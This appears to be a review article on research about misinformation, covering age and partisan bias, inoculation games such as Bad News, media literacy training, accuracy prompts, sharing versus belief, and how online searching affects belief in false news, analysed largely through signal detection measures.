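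The surveys also included hyperpartisan headlines, which are heavily slanted but not verifiably false. Older people rated these as more accurate than younger people did, especially when the headlines suited their party. Older people were also more loyal to their party and more hostile towards the other side. A standard headline task leaves out hyperpartisan news, but dubious websites publish a lot of it alongside false stories. Studies of browsing count every visit to such a site, whatever the person read there. Older people can therefore reject false headlines in an experiment and still spend more time on sites that publish false stories.

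Research in two countries supports the role of partisanship. In *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) used signal detection theory to compare two explanations, weaker discrimination and stronger partisan bias, with 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the United States. Older people showed more partisan bias in what they believed and shared. In CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025), Van Boven says older people were more likely to believe and share information that suited their party, whether it was true or false.

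Analytical thinking also seems to help older people less. Lyons told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that cognitive reflection increases with age but its link with discernment weakens. He suggests that older people rely more on what they already know, which saves effort but makes their judgments of political news more partisan.

Older Americans also follow much more news, so they can share more false stories even if they are more careful about what they share. Suppose an older person sees 40 false stories in a year and shares 5% of them, while a younger person sees 10 and shares 10%. The older person shares two false stories and the younger person shares one. The effect of repetition, which Lyons found to be strongest after 60, would add to this difference if people who follow more news also see the same false stories more often.

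But partisanship is unlikely to be the whole answer. In the talk *Dubious News and the Aging American*, Lyons reports that older Americans also read and share more unreliable health information, much of which has no obvious connection to either party.

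## Do interventions improve discernment or only increase doubt?

Games, videos and lessons about misinformation usually lower people's belief in false news. Researchers disagree about whether these interventions also make people better at telling true news from false, because part of the drop may come from a general suspicion that lowers belief in true news too. They disagree most about inoculation, which warns people about manipulation before they meet it. Three teams have reanalysed inoculation experiments with signal detection methods. Two found that people became more suspicious of news in general without clearly getting better at telling true from false. The third, which had the most data on inoculation, found that people did get better at this and did not become more suspicious.

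### Games and videos as a vaccine

Inoculation is named after vaccination. It exposes people to weak examples of manipulation so that they will resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. In the best-known version, a browser game called Bad News, the player acts as a fake-news producer who has to gain followers without losing all credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game, covers misinformation about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, put similar lessons into five short videos.

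In the early experiments, people rated the reliability of a set of posts from 1 to 7 before and after playing a game. If ratings of the false posts fell, the researchers counted the game as a success. They paid much less attention to the true posts. In a 2020 study, for example, Basol and colleagues showed people 18 false posts and three true ones, but their article covered only the false ones.

An intervention can reduce belief in false posts without improving discernment. Suppose a group with a d′ of 1 accepts 84% of true posts and 50% of false ones. After playing a game, its members become stricter but no better at telling the two apart, and they accept 69% of true posts and 31% of false ones. A researcher who looks only at the false posts will report a 19-point improvement, although the difference score rises by only 4 points and d′ stays at 1.

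### More caution, little sign of skill

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, found five papers on Bad News and Go Viral! for which they could get ratings of both true and false posts. They measured discrimination with the AUC. For response bias they used an index called B″D:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

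H is the share of true posts that a person accepts, and F is the share of false posts they accept. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the person leans towards answering "false". Imaginary study A from earlier, with 50% of true and 20% of false items accepted, scores +0.6, and study B, with 80% and 50%, scores −0.6. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the index at each of the six boundaries on the 7-point scale and averaged the results.

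| What people played, and the true posts they rated | AUC before → after | B″D before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, very famous true stories | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, obscure true stories | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Tetris, same obscure stories | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, true COVID-19 news | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

The improvement in the first row comes from 13,564 players, so it is not due to chance, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of posts. The two true ones said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these 6.10 out of 7 before the game, and even a very suspicious person would be unlikely to start doubting them. The false posts were invented and less clear-cut, such as a report that a pay dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*,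 so their ratings had more room to fall. In the second row, where the true posts were about as obscure as the false ones, players lowered their ratings of both, and the AUC did not change significantly.

In the eight comparisons where people played an intervention game, the AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations, which is statistically significant. It also rose by 0.09 in the five control comparisons, where people played Tetris or no game. The difference of 0.08 between the two groups of comparisons is not significant (P = 0.61). Response bias rose by 0.57 with an intervention game and by 0.16 in the controls, a significant difference (P = 0.012).

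These results are better evidence that people became more cautious than that they did not get better at telling true posts from false ones. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the extra gain in AUC of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which leaves room for a useful improvement. Most of the experiments had only two or three true posts, so each person's AUC was very rough and the noise could easily hide a modest effect. The paper's title is therefore worded more firmly than the evidence justifies.

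The pooled estimate of the increase in caution is probably too large as well. For two of the papers, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham converted a statistic that covered all the repeated tests into Cohen's d. In one experiment with five tests, this gives a d of 1.40, although the index rose only from −0.16 to 0.14. Given the spread in the other studies, that rise would be about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Several of the experiments separately show an increase, so the direction is clear.

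Other researchers then repeated the Bad News experiment with more true tweets. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, all four teams found that the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as it lowered belief in false ones. The game made answers more conservative but had little or no effect on sensitivity.

Players who answer more conservatively may demand stronger evidence before they call a post reliable, find all posts less believable, or just use the scale differently. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations, so more conservative answers don't necessarily mean more distrust.

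### The largest analysis finds the reverse

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its hierarchical Bayesian model estimated the effect across all the experiments while allowing it to vary between them. Both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. Van der Linden, a co-author, helped to develop the game Bad News.

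In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the analysis for its preregistration and its open data and code. His one serious reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false posts with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them does not remove it. Stafford still moved towards thinking that inoculation works. But he also points to a 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, an independent team that collected new data and found that participants became more skeptical without getting better at telling true from false.

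An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), did include other groups' work. It covered 42 studies and used conventional difference scores. Inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations (0.13 to 0.28), though only 12 studies measured it. Belief in misinformation fell by 0.36 in 31 studies, and belief in real information rose by 0.20 in 26.

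A rise in belief in real information is the opposite of general suspicion, but it is weak evidence about games such as Bad News. Lu and colleagues included inoculations against particular falsehoods, such as those about climate change, and the rise was stronger for climate change. A lesson that explains what climate scientists agree on should make people readier to believe true statements about climate science, but Bad News gives players no such facts about the posts they will rate.

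### A third analysis, with few inoculated people

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, posted in 2025, is a network meta-analysis of seven treatments. This method uses shared control groups to compare treatments that researchers never tested against each other. The paper uses raw answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. The main analysis covers 19,260 of those people, and the table gives its estimates for four of the treatments, with 95% credible intervals. A positive change in c means more "false" answers.

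| Treatment | People treated | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | +0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | +0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |

Media literacy training probably improved discrimination slightly, so the abstract goes too far in concluding that inoculation, media literacy training and letter writing all made people stricter without improving discrimination. The lower end of the interval for media literacy is −0.002, and under the model there is about a 97% chance that the training helped. For a person with a d′ of 1.19 and no leaning toward "true" or "false", the media literacy estimates for discrimination and strictness would together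 lower acceptance of false headlines from 28% to 23% and of true ones from 72% to 70%. The inoculation estimates would lower both by 3 or 4 percentage points.

The abstract also reports that discrimination improved after three to four weeks. The supplement shows that it was the control group that improved, with d′ 0.15 higher after three weeks and 0.18 higher after four. Relative to the control group, inoculated people scored 0.22 lower at four weeks than immediately after the lesson. The later tests may have had easier headlines. That happened in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's study of Go Viral!, where both the players and a group that played Tetris discerned better a week later, on a new and easier set of posts.

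### What could explain the disagreement?

The three analyses' results on discrimination are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The network meta-analysis included 729 inoculated people, and its interval is wide enough to include a gain of 0.14 in d′. The interval from Modirrousta-Galian and Higham is also wide. Simchon and colleagues had far more data, so they could detect an improvement that the other two analyses would miss. The disagreement about caution is harder to resolve, because two of the analyses detected an increase and the one with the most data did not.

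The choice of test posts may explain part of the result. In the Bad News experiments, researchers wrote many of the false posts and designed each to display one of the techniques the game teaches. A player who learns to notice conspiracy theories should do better on a post that contains one. Whether this helps with false news in general depends on how much more often false news uses these techniques than true news does.

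Emotional language is a poor guide to whether a headline is true. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, of which 52% evoked negative feelings, 30% evoked positive ones and 18% were neutral. Someone who distrusts emotional headlines would doubt much of this accurate reporting. In five experiments described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, inoculation against emotional language helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true content from false only when researchers had first prompted them to think about accuracy.

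The same lesson can raise d′ if the "signal" is manipulation and leave it unchanged if the signal is falsehood. Simchon and colleagues describe their outcome as discrimination between reliable and unreliable news. The result depends as much on the control posts as on the manipulative ones. If the control posts are plain and clearly reliable, people can become warier of manipulation without rejecting those posts. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's data, the game Bad News made players stricter with a set of ambiguous posts (response bias, B″D, rose from 0.21 to 0.36) but hardly at all with a clearer set (0.14 to 0.17).

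The network meta-analysis also treated the ratings differently. It converted all scales to yes/no answers and counted the midpoint of scales with an odd number of points as missing. It excluded participants with missing values and lost about 28% of participants in all. This matters most for inoculation, because the Bad News and Go Viral! studies used 7-point scales. People who often choose the midpoint are probably the least certain, so the remaining participants may not be typical. If a game changes how often players choose the midpoint, the exclusions could also create differences between the treated and control groups that random assignment had prevented.

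Yes/no coding also hides some changes. The false posts in the largest Bad News study already had an average rating of 2.61, well below the midpoint of 4. A player who lowers their rating of such a post from 3 to 1 has become more certain, but both ratings count as "not reliable", so d′ stays the same. The AUC can detect the change, but it is also affected by some shifts in how people use the scale.

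The analyses make different comparisons. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham estimated the change from before to after in each group, then subtracted one pooled average from the other. The control average came from only five comparisons, so the difference was imprecise. Some of the game studies had no control group of their own. A model avoids that problem if it compares inoculated and control participants within the same experiments, on the same posts.

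An experiment could separate these explanations by having people judge true and false posts, each written in both emotional and neutral language. If inoculation teaches players only to recognize the technique, they should reject emotional posts more often, whether true or false. If it makes them generally suspicious, they should also reject true neutral posts more often. A gain in discernment would require them to reject false posts more often than true ones written in the same style.

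Some evidence suggests that inoculation does not have to increase suspicion. In exploratory analyses, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy improved people's judgments of false statements against climate action by 0.11 standard deviations and did not meaningfully change their judgments of true statements. The benefit was small and measured on one topic, but it came without the harm to judgments of true information that the critics found with Bad News.

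### Does media literacy training do better?

Media literacy training varies more widely, from short lists of tips to courses with several sessions. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combines 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and reports much more favourable results than the network meta-analysis. The training improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations, reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 and reduced sharing of it by 1.04.

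The discernment figure takes true news into account, but the meta-analysis reports no separate measure of response bias, so it is unclear how much of the 0.76 reflects skill. With yes/no answers, caution alone is unlikely to produce so large an effect. If a person with a d′ of 1.19 loses a strong bias towards answering "true" (a c of −0.5), the gap between the shares of true and false headlines they judge true widens only from 40 to 45 percentage points. That is about 0.2 standard deviations if people's discernment scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Rating scales can produce a larger distortion, so the average effect probably reflects some real learning and an unknown amount of caution.

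Different lessons and participants could explain much of the contrast with the network meta-analysis. The effects were larger with several sessions than with one, and larger among college students than among adults recruited on platforms such as MTurk. The network meta-analysis includes large survey experiments in the United States and India that gave people a brief lesson. A course that works in a classroom may therefore have little effect when shortened to a page of tips.

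Pfänder and Altay's ongoing meta-analysis of interventions should eventually help answer this question. By June 2025 they had coded 13 experiments with 18,654 participants, nearly two-thirds of them from a single paper on media literacy. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions improve discrimination or just make people more skeptical. The experiments tested warnings, labels, literacy lessons and similar measures, but no inoculation games, so these early results could not have settled the dispute over those games.

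Some newer reviews still can't show whether interventions improve discernment or only increase doubt. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it covers only how credible people find misleading content and how willing they are to share it.

### Practice with feedback

People may not need rules to tell true headlines from false ones. In a study of 327 Americans, participants said they had used a rule they could describe for only 6% of their judgments, yet they discerned well above chance. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite this study, and therefore designed training that teaches through examples instead of tips, much as trainee doctors learn to recognise dangerous skin marks. In the training, which used 64 headlines, participants first saw labelled groups of all true or all false headlines. They then classified a mixture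 themselves and learned after each answer whether they were right.

The results from three experiments are promising but uneven. In the first (214 people), practice improved discernment significantly, although a Bayesian test gave only weak support. The second (483 people) added badges for good performance, and the effect shrank. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspected that the badges had discouraged people by letting them see their performance fall as the headlines got harder during training. In the third (438 people), they ordered the headlines from hard to easy instead and found a significant improvement with strong Bayesian support.

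That explanation fits the results, but the researchers changed the order between experiments instead of assigning it randomly, so differences between the participants or chance could also have produced the contrast. An earlier version with 42 practice headlines had failed. It is also unclear how well the learning transfers, since people might learn what separates fact-checked fakes from mainstream headlines without getting better at judging other news.

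Feedback may also fix the weakness of the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added feedback exercises to inoculation games in two preregistered laboratory studies and found better discernment. The team, which includes van der Linden and Roozenbeek, acknowledges that the games may affect how people judge real news. The network meta-analysis adds little evidence about feedback, because only 57 people in its main analysis received feedback alone.

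### Fact-checks written by AI

Another approach gives readers a verdict on each headline instead of training them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but unlike fact-checks by people, its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment overall. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its fact-check was inconclusive.

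A checker that catches nearly every false headline can therefore still do harm by making readers doubt true ones. Current models are far more capable than the one in this trial, so its average result may not apply to them. A new trial would have to measure how often a current model is wrong or unsure, and how much its answers influence readers in those cases.

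## Do these ratings show what people believe outside the experiment?

A rating in a headline task shows what someone concludes when a researcher asks whether a headline is accurate. Outside the experiment, people often scroll past headlines without asking that. They can also look a story up, and they see much more true news than false. The measured gap may therefore overstate how well people judge news in everyday life, and it does not by itself show how many of the stories they accept as true are false.

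### Judging a headline and sharing it

People separate true headlines from false ones far less when they decide what to share than when they judge accuracy. In the COVID-19 study by Pennycook and colleagues, the gap between true and false headlines was 0.66 standard deviations among people who judged accuracy and 0.12 among those who said whether they would consider sharing each post. The published figures imply that the sharing group would consider sharing about 44% of the false headlines and about half of the true ones, while the other group rated 33% of the false headlines and 65% of the true ones accurate. A general reluctance to share can't explain the smaller gap, because it would have lowered the figure for false headlines too.

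The contrast was even greater for political news. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, recruited 1,015 Americans on MTurk who said they would consider sharing political content. Each person either judged the accuracy of 36 headlines or decided whether to share them. Half the headlines were false, and half favoured each party. The table shows how many percentage points more often people answered "yes" to one kind of headline than to the other.

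| Comparison | Judging accuracy | Deciding whether to share |
|---|---|---|
| True against false headlines | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Own party's headlines against the other party's | 10.1 | 19.3 |

One false headline reported that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it. Counting shares would greatly overstate how many people believe such a story.

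In four later experiments reported by PsyPost, 2,423 Democrats and Republicans also showed higher truth sensitivity when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. The difference between the two tasks therefore doesn't come only from measuring discernment by subtracting percentages.

Belief still influences sharing. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a 2026 study of Chinese readers, found that people were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had judged that claim true. But the readers judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may have made them think about accuracy more than usual.

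### Why would people share what they doubt?

Pennycook and colleagues compare three explanations for the sharing of false political news. People may be confused about what is true, care more about other things, such as their party, or not be thinking about accuracy when they share. When asked directly, most people said it was very important to share only accurate news.

To estimate how much each explanation contributes, the researchers ran another experiment with 710 people. A control group only decided whether to share each headline, while the others rated its accuracy immediately beforehand. Rating accuracy stopped people from sharing 51% of the false headlines they would otherwise have shared, and the researchers attribute the sharing of these headlines to inattention. People believed another 33%, and they would share the remaining 16% despite calling them inaccurate.

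This method probably overestimates how often people share false headlines because of inattention. After telling a researcher that a headline is false, a person may be embarrassed to admit that they would share it anyway. The method would count their reluctance as evidence of inattention, although they might still share the story in private.

A subtler reminder partly avoids this problem. Participants first rate the accuracy of a single neutral headline, supposedly for another study, and then decide which other headlines they would share. In two experiments with political news, this made the sharing gap between true and false headlines 2.0 and 2.4 times as large, because people became less willing to share the false ones. In the COVID-19 research, it was 2.8 times as large.

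These ratios make the changes sound larger than they were. The COVID-19 reminder raised the gap in sharing between true and false headlines from 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations, still far below the 0.66 for accuracy judgments. The reminder may have been too weak to hold people's attention, or they may have had other reasons to share. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), Pennycook and Rand note that researchers still need to find out how long such reminders work and whether people get used to them.

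Rewards also affect what people share. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* describes six experiments with 951 people in which social rewards and punishments, similar to likes and dislikes, depended on whether a post was true. This considerably increased the proportion of true posts among those people shared.

### Does the question itself improve judgment?

If one question about accuracy can change later decisions, asking about every headline may change the judgments that researchers want to measure. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that these questions may have increased discernment in the studies they collected. They expect people to be less discerning, and perhaps less skeptical, when they browse social media.

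A direct test would have to measure what people believe without asking them. Pennycook and colleagues leave open whether people who aren't thinking about accuracy have no belief either way or assume that a story is true.

An experiment on sharing provides indirect evidence. In *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) asked 3,157 Americans to judge headlines about politics and COVID-19. People were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they also had to say whether they would share each one. This may be because people want to be consistent, and so hesitate to call a story false just after agreeing to share it. Epstein told MIT News that each question acts as a prompt, so asking both together can undermine people's judgment.

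Thinking about sharing can therefore affect what people say they believe, as well as what they share. Sultan and colleagues left out people who answered both whether they believed a headline and whether they would share it. Social media users see a share button on every post, so they may be worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the study's estimate suggests.

### Guesses, careless clicks and party loyalty

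People can answer "yes" in a headline task without believing the headline. In most studies they must choose an answer even if they have no idea, so some wrong answers are guesses. Suppose people know the answer for 36% of headlines and guess about the rest, saying "true" half the time. They would accept 68% of the true headlines and 32% of the false ones, almost exactly the averages in Sultan and colleagues' data. In this extreme case, people would accept about a third of the false headlines without believing any of them.

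People probably do believe some of the false headlines they accept, but yes/no answers alone can't show how many. Adding a "don't know" option or a question about confidence would help. Neither fully solves the problem, because some people who choose "don't know" would do better than chance if they guessed.

Careless answers also distort the results, especially for absurd headlines. If one participant in ten clicks at random, about 5% of all participants will rate even a ridiculous headline as accurate by chance. So when 5% of people in a survey endorse a bizarre story, it may be that none of them believe it. But carelessness doesn't explain the contrast between judging and sharing, which was similar at all levels of attentiveness in the COVID-19 study.

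Some participants may call a story true to support their party, even if they don't really believe it. Researchers can test for this by paying people for correct answers, so that answering out of party loyalty can cost them money.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans and found that paying people for accurate ratings reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Most of the change came from true news that favoured the other party, which people rated as more accurate when they were paid. Payment also closed about half of the gap in accuracy between liberals and conservatives. When the researchers instead paid people to identify news that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

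The improvement when people are paid for correct answers doesn't prove that unpaid answers were insincere, because money may also make people think harder or guess which answer the researchers consider correct. In the network meta-analysis of interventions, the gain from financial incentives would raise an average person's share of correct answers only from 72% to 76%. Most mistakes would remain even with payment, so insincerity is unlikely to explain most of them.

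### Looking a story up

Headline tasks usually measure judgments people make without help. Outside an experiment, people can search for more information, as many media literacy guides recommend. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching increased belief in false news.

The researchers used real-time sampling, choosing popular articles each day from mainstream and low-quality news sites. In most of the experiments, participants read them on the original websites within two or three days of publication. They classified each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible for them to determine. Six professional fact-checkers did the same, and the researchers labelled each article according to the fact-checkers' most common answer.

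In experiments 1 and 5, the researchers randomly assigned people to search for information or not. In experiments 2 to 4, people judged an article, searched for information and judged it again. The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people called true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | All true articles | Change in the gap | True articles, low-quality sites | True articles, mainstream sites |
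|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2 | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 | +8.1 | −2.4 |
| 3: same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 | +11.5 | about 0 |
| 4: COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 | +8.5 | about 0 |
| 5: search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 | +23.0 | +9.1 |

Belief in false articles rose with searching in every experiment. In experiment 1 it rose from about 30% to 36%, even though people could answer "could not determine" instead of guessing. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed to "false".

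But searching also raised belief in true articles, so its effect on discernment is much less clear. The gap between belief in true and false articles widened in two experiments and narrowed in three. A rough calculation from the published P values suggests that only the 5-point drop in experiment 2 is too large to be easily explained by chance. Overall, searching made people more likely to answer "true", which in signal detection terms looks more like a change in response bias than a loss of ability.

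Searching helped most with true articles from low-quality sites. In all five experiments, it raised belief in these articles more than it raised belief in false ones. A reader who doubts an unfamiliar website may learn that a story is real by finding it elsewhere. Searching had less room to raise belief in mainstream articles, because 65% to 80% of people who had not searched already called them true.

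The labels are a weakness of this evidence because the fact-checkers agreed only moderately with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still be labeled false if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effects were in the same direction, but two of the four reported effects were no longer statistically significant. Another weakness is that the experiments ran between 2019 and 2021, and search engines have changed since then.

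### What people find when they search

Searching for a story online may mislead people when reliable sites have published little about it, a gap researchers call a data void. Low-quality sites often copy stories from one another, so a reader looking for confirmation can find several pages that seem to provide it.

In experiment 5, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the top ten Google results. They rated the sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess the reliability of news websites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Compared with the control group, belief in false articles was higher among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

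The results depended heavily on the search terms. When people entered an article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the headline or address.

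Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, reanalysed 765 of these searches. People believed the misleading article after 46% of them. Those who correctly rejected it made more searches on average (1.8 against 1.5), used fewer words from the headline and found slightly more reliable sites.

Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how people search, not in searching itself, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because people chose their own search terms. Someone who suspects that an article is false may look for a fact-check, while someone who believes it may enter the headline. People's beliefs could therefore have shaped their search terms, rather than the reverse. The same objection applies to Aslett and colleagues' comparison of people who saw reliable sites with people who saw unreliable ones.

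To study search terms separately from people's beliefs, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write searches about the 17 false articles from experiment 5. The quality of the results depended on which part of the article the model used. Poor first searches improved when the model wrote new ones using the titles and summaries of the results. In another study, with human participants, tips built into the search page had little effect, though people who read the full list of results seemed to search better.

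Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023) found more favourable effects of searching in *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*. They invited 183 students in Italy and Switzerland to search for information about six odd news stories, three true and three false. Ratings of the true stories rose, while ratings of the false ones did not change significantly. However, on average only 39% of participants searched, and those who did may have been unusually motivated.

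In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, searching online lowered 104 people's average credibility rating for misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos, and without true videos for comparison, the drop doesn't show better discernment.

Differences in the material probably explain part of the contrast with Aslett and colleagues' results. A search is more likely to find a correction for a well-known myth than for a new story from an obscure website. But the availability of corrections can't be the whole explanation, because searching also raised belief in false articles even months after they were published, and in false articles about COVID-19.

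### When most news is true

The base rate is the share of false items among all the items a person sees. It does not affect discernment as long as people judge each headline the same way, but it greatly affects which of their judgments are wrong.

In Sultan and colleagues' data, participants accepted 68.51% of true headlines and 32.76% of false ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 headlines, first with the usual equal mix of true and false headlines and then with 5% false ones.

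| | 50% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 343 | 651 |
| False headlines accepted | 164 | 16 |
| True headlines rejected | 157 | 299 |
| False headlines rejected | 336 | 34 |
| Share of accepted headlines that are false | 32% | 2.5% |
| Share of rejected headlines that are true | 32% | 90% |

If 5% of news is false, nearly everything people accept is true, but nine-tenths of what they reject is also true. Someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time, compared with about 68% for these participants. That doesn't make believing everything a good policy, because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

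The 5% is only an illustration, because the real share depends on the person and on what counts as false. Before their field experiment on Twitter, Pennycook and colleagues selected users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy. Even among these users, only 0.9% of shared news links led to fake news sites, but 45.7% led to hyperpartisan sites, which publish misleading stories alongside accurate ones.

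The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whatever the mix of true and false headlines. According to signal detection theory, they should adjust to the mix. Someone who knows that 95% of headlines are true and wants to be right as often as possible should accept a headline on very little evidence. With a d′ of 0.93, the best threshold would lead them to accept more than 99% of the false headlines as well.

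Experiments that varied the share of false headlines give mixed evidence on whether people adjust to that share. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, found that it affected neither accuracy ratings nor discernment, but that a higher share of false news lowered people's trust in the news and made them overconfident in their own judgment. Orchinik and colleagues, in *Uncommon Errors*, found that people adjusted, making fewer mistakes on whichever kind of headline was more common.

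If people do adapt, they should accept more of both true and false headlines in everyday life than in a typical experiment. They would reject fewer true headlines, so the 90% in the table would be too high, but each false story they saw would be more likely to fool them. An experiment lasting a few minutes may also be too short to change expectations people formed over years of reading the news.

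### Judgments in ordinary use

The Twitter experiment tested an accuracy reminder during people's normal use of the platform. Pennycook and colleagues sent 5,379 users a private message asking how accurate a non-political headline was. They randomised the date of the message, then compared users who had received it with those who had not yet received it. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sites that users linked to rose by 2.1%, or by 4.8% counting only days on which people would have tweeted anyway.

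The effect was small, but many users may never have read the message. The effect appeared only when people shared someone else's post without adding a comment, which presumably takes less thought than writing something. This pattern supports the idea that inattention contributes to sharing. The experiment can't show how well people tell true stories from false ones, though, because the researchers rated whole websites and did not ask users what they believed.

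Researchers can measure both belief and behaviour on a simulated social media site. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) used one to test 415 people in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*. Telling participants that most people don't share misinformation, and that sharing it is wrong, reduced belief in false claims and improved discrimination between true and false ones. The site was more realistic than a list of headlines, but participants still knew they were in a study.

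Another approach is to ask people about claims they could have come across in daily life. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) tested how well Americans could tell apart widely circulating true and false claims about politics and public health, and compared this ability with their self-reported and recorded social media use. Heavier users were not noticeably worse at it. Small positive relations appeared with self-reported use but not with recorded use, so they may come from errors in people's reports.

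That result does not rule out inattention while scrolling, because participants could still think carefully when they answered the survey. Sultan and colleagues recommend getting closer to the moment of reading through experience sampling, in which researchers question people repeatedly during their daily lives. This method would still interrupt normal reading with a question about accuracy.

Pfänder and Altay suggest that people also protect themselves from false news by relying on reputable sources and avoiding unreliable ones. Someone who does this may see few false stories even if they judge individual headlines poorly. A headline task can't measure this protection, because the researcher chooses what the person reads.
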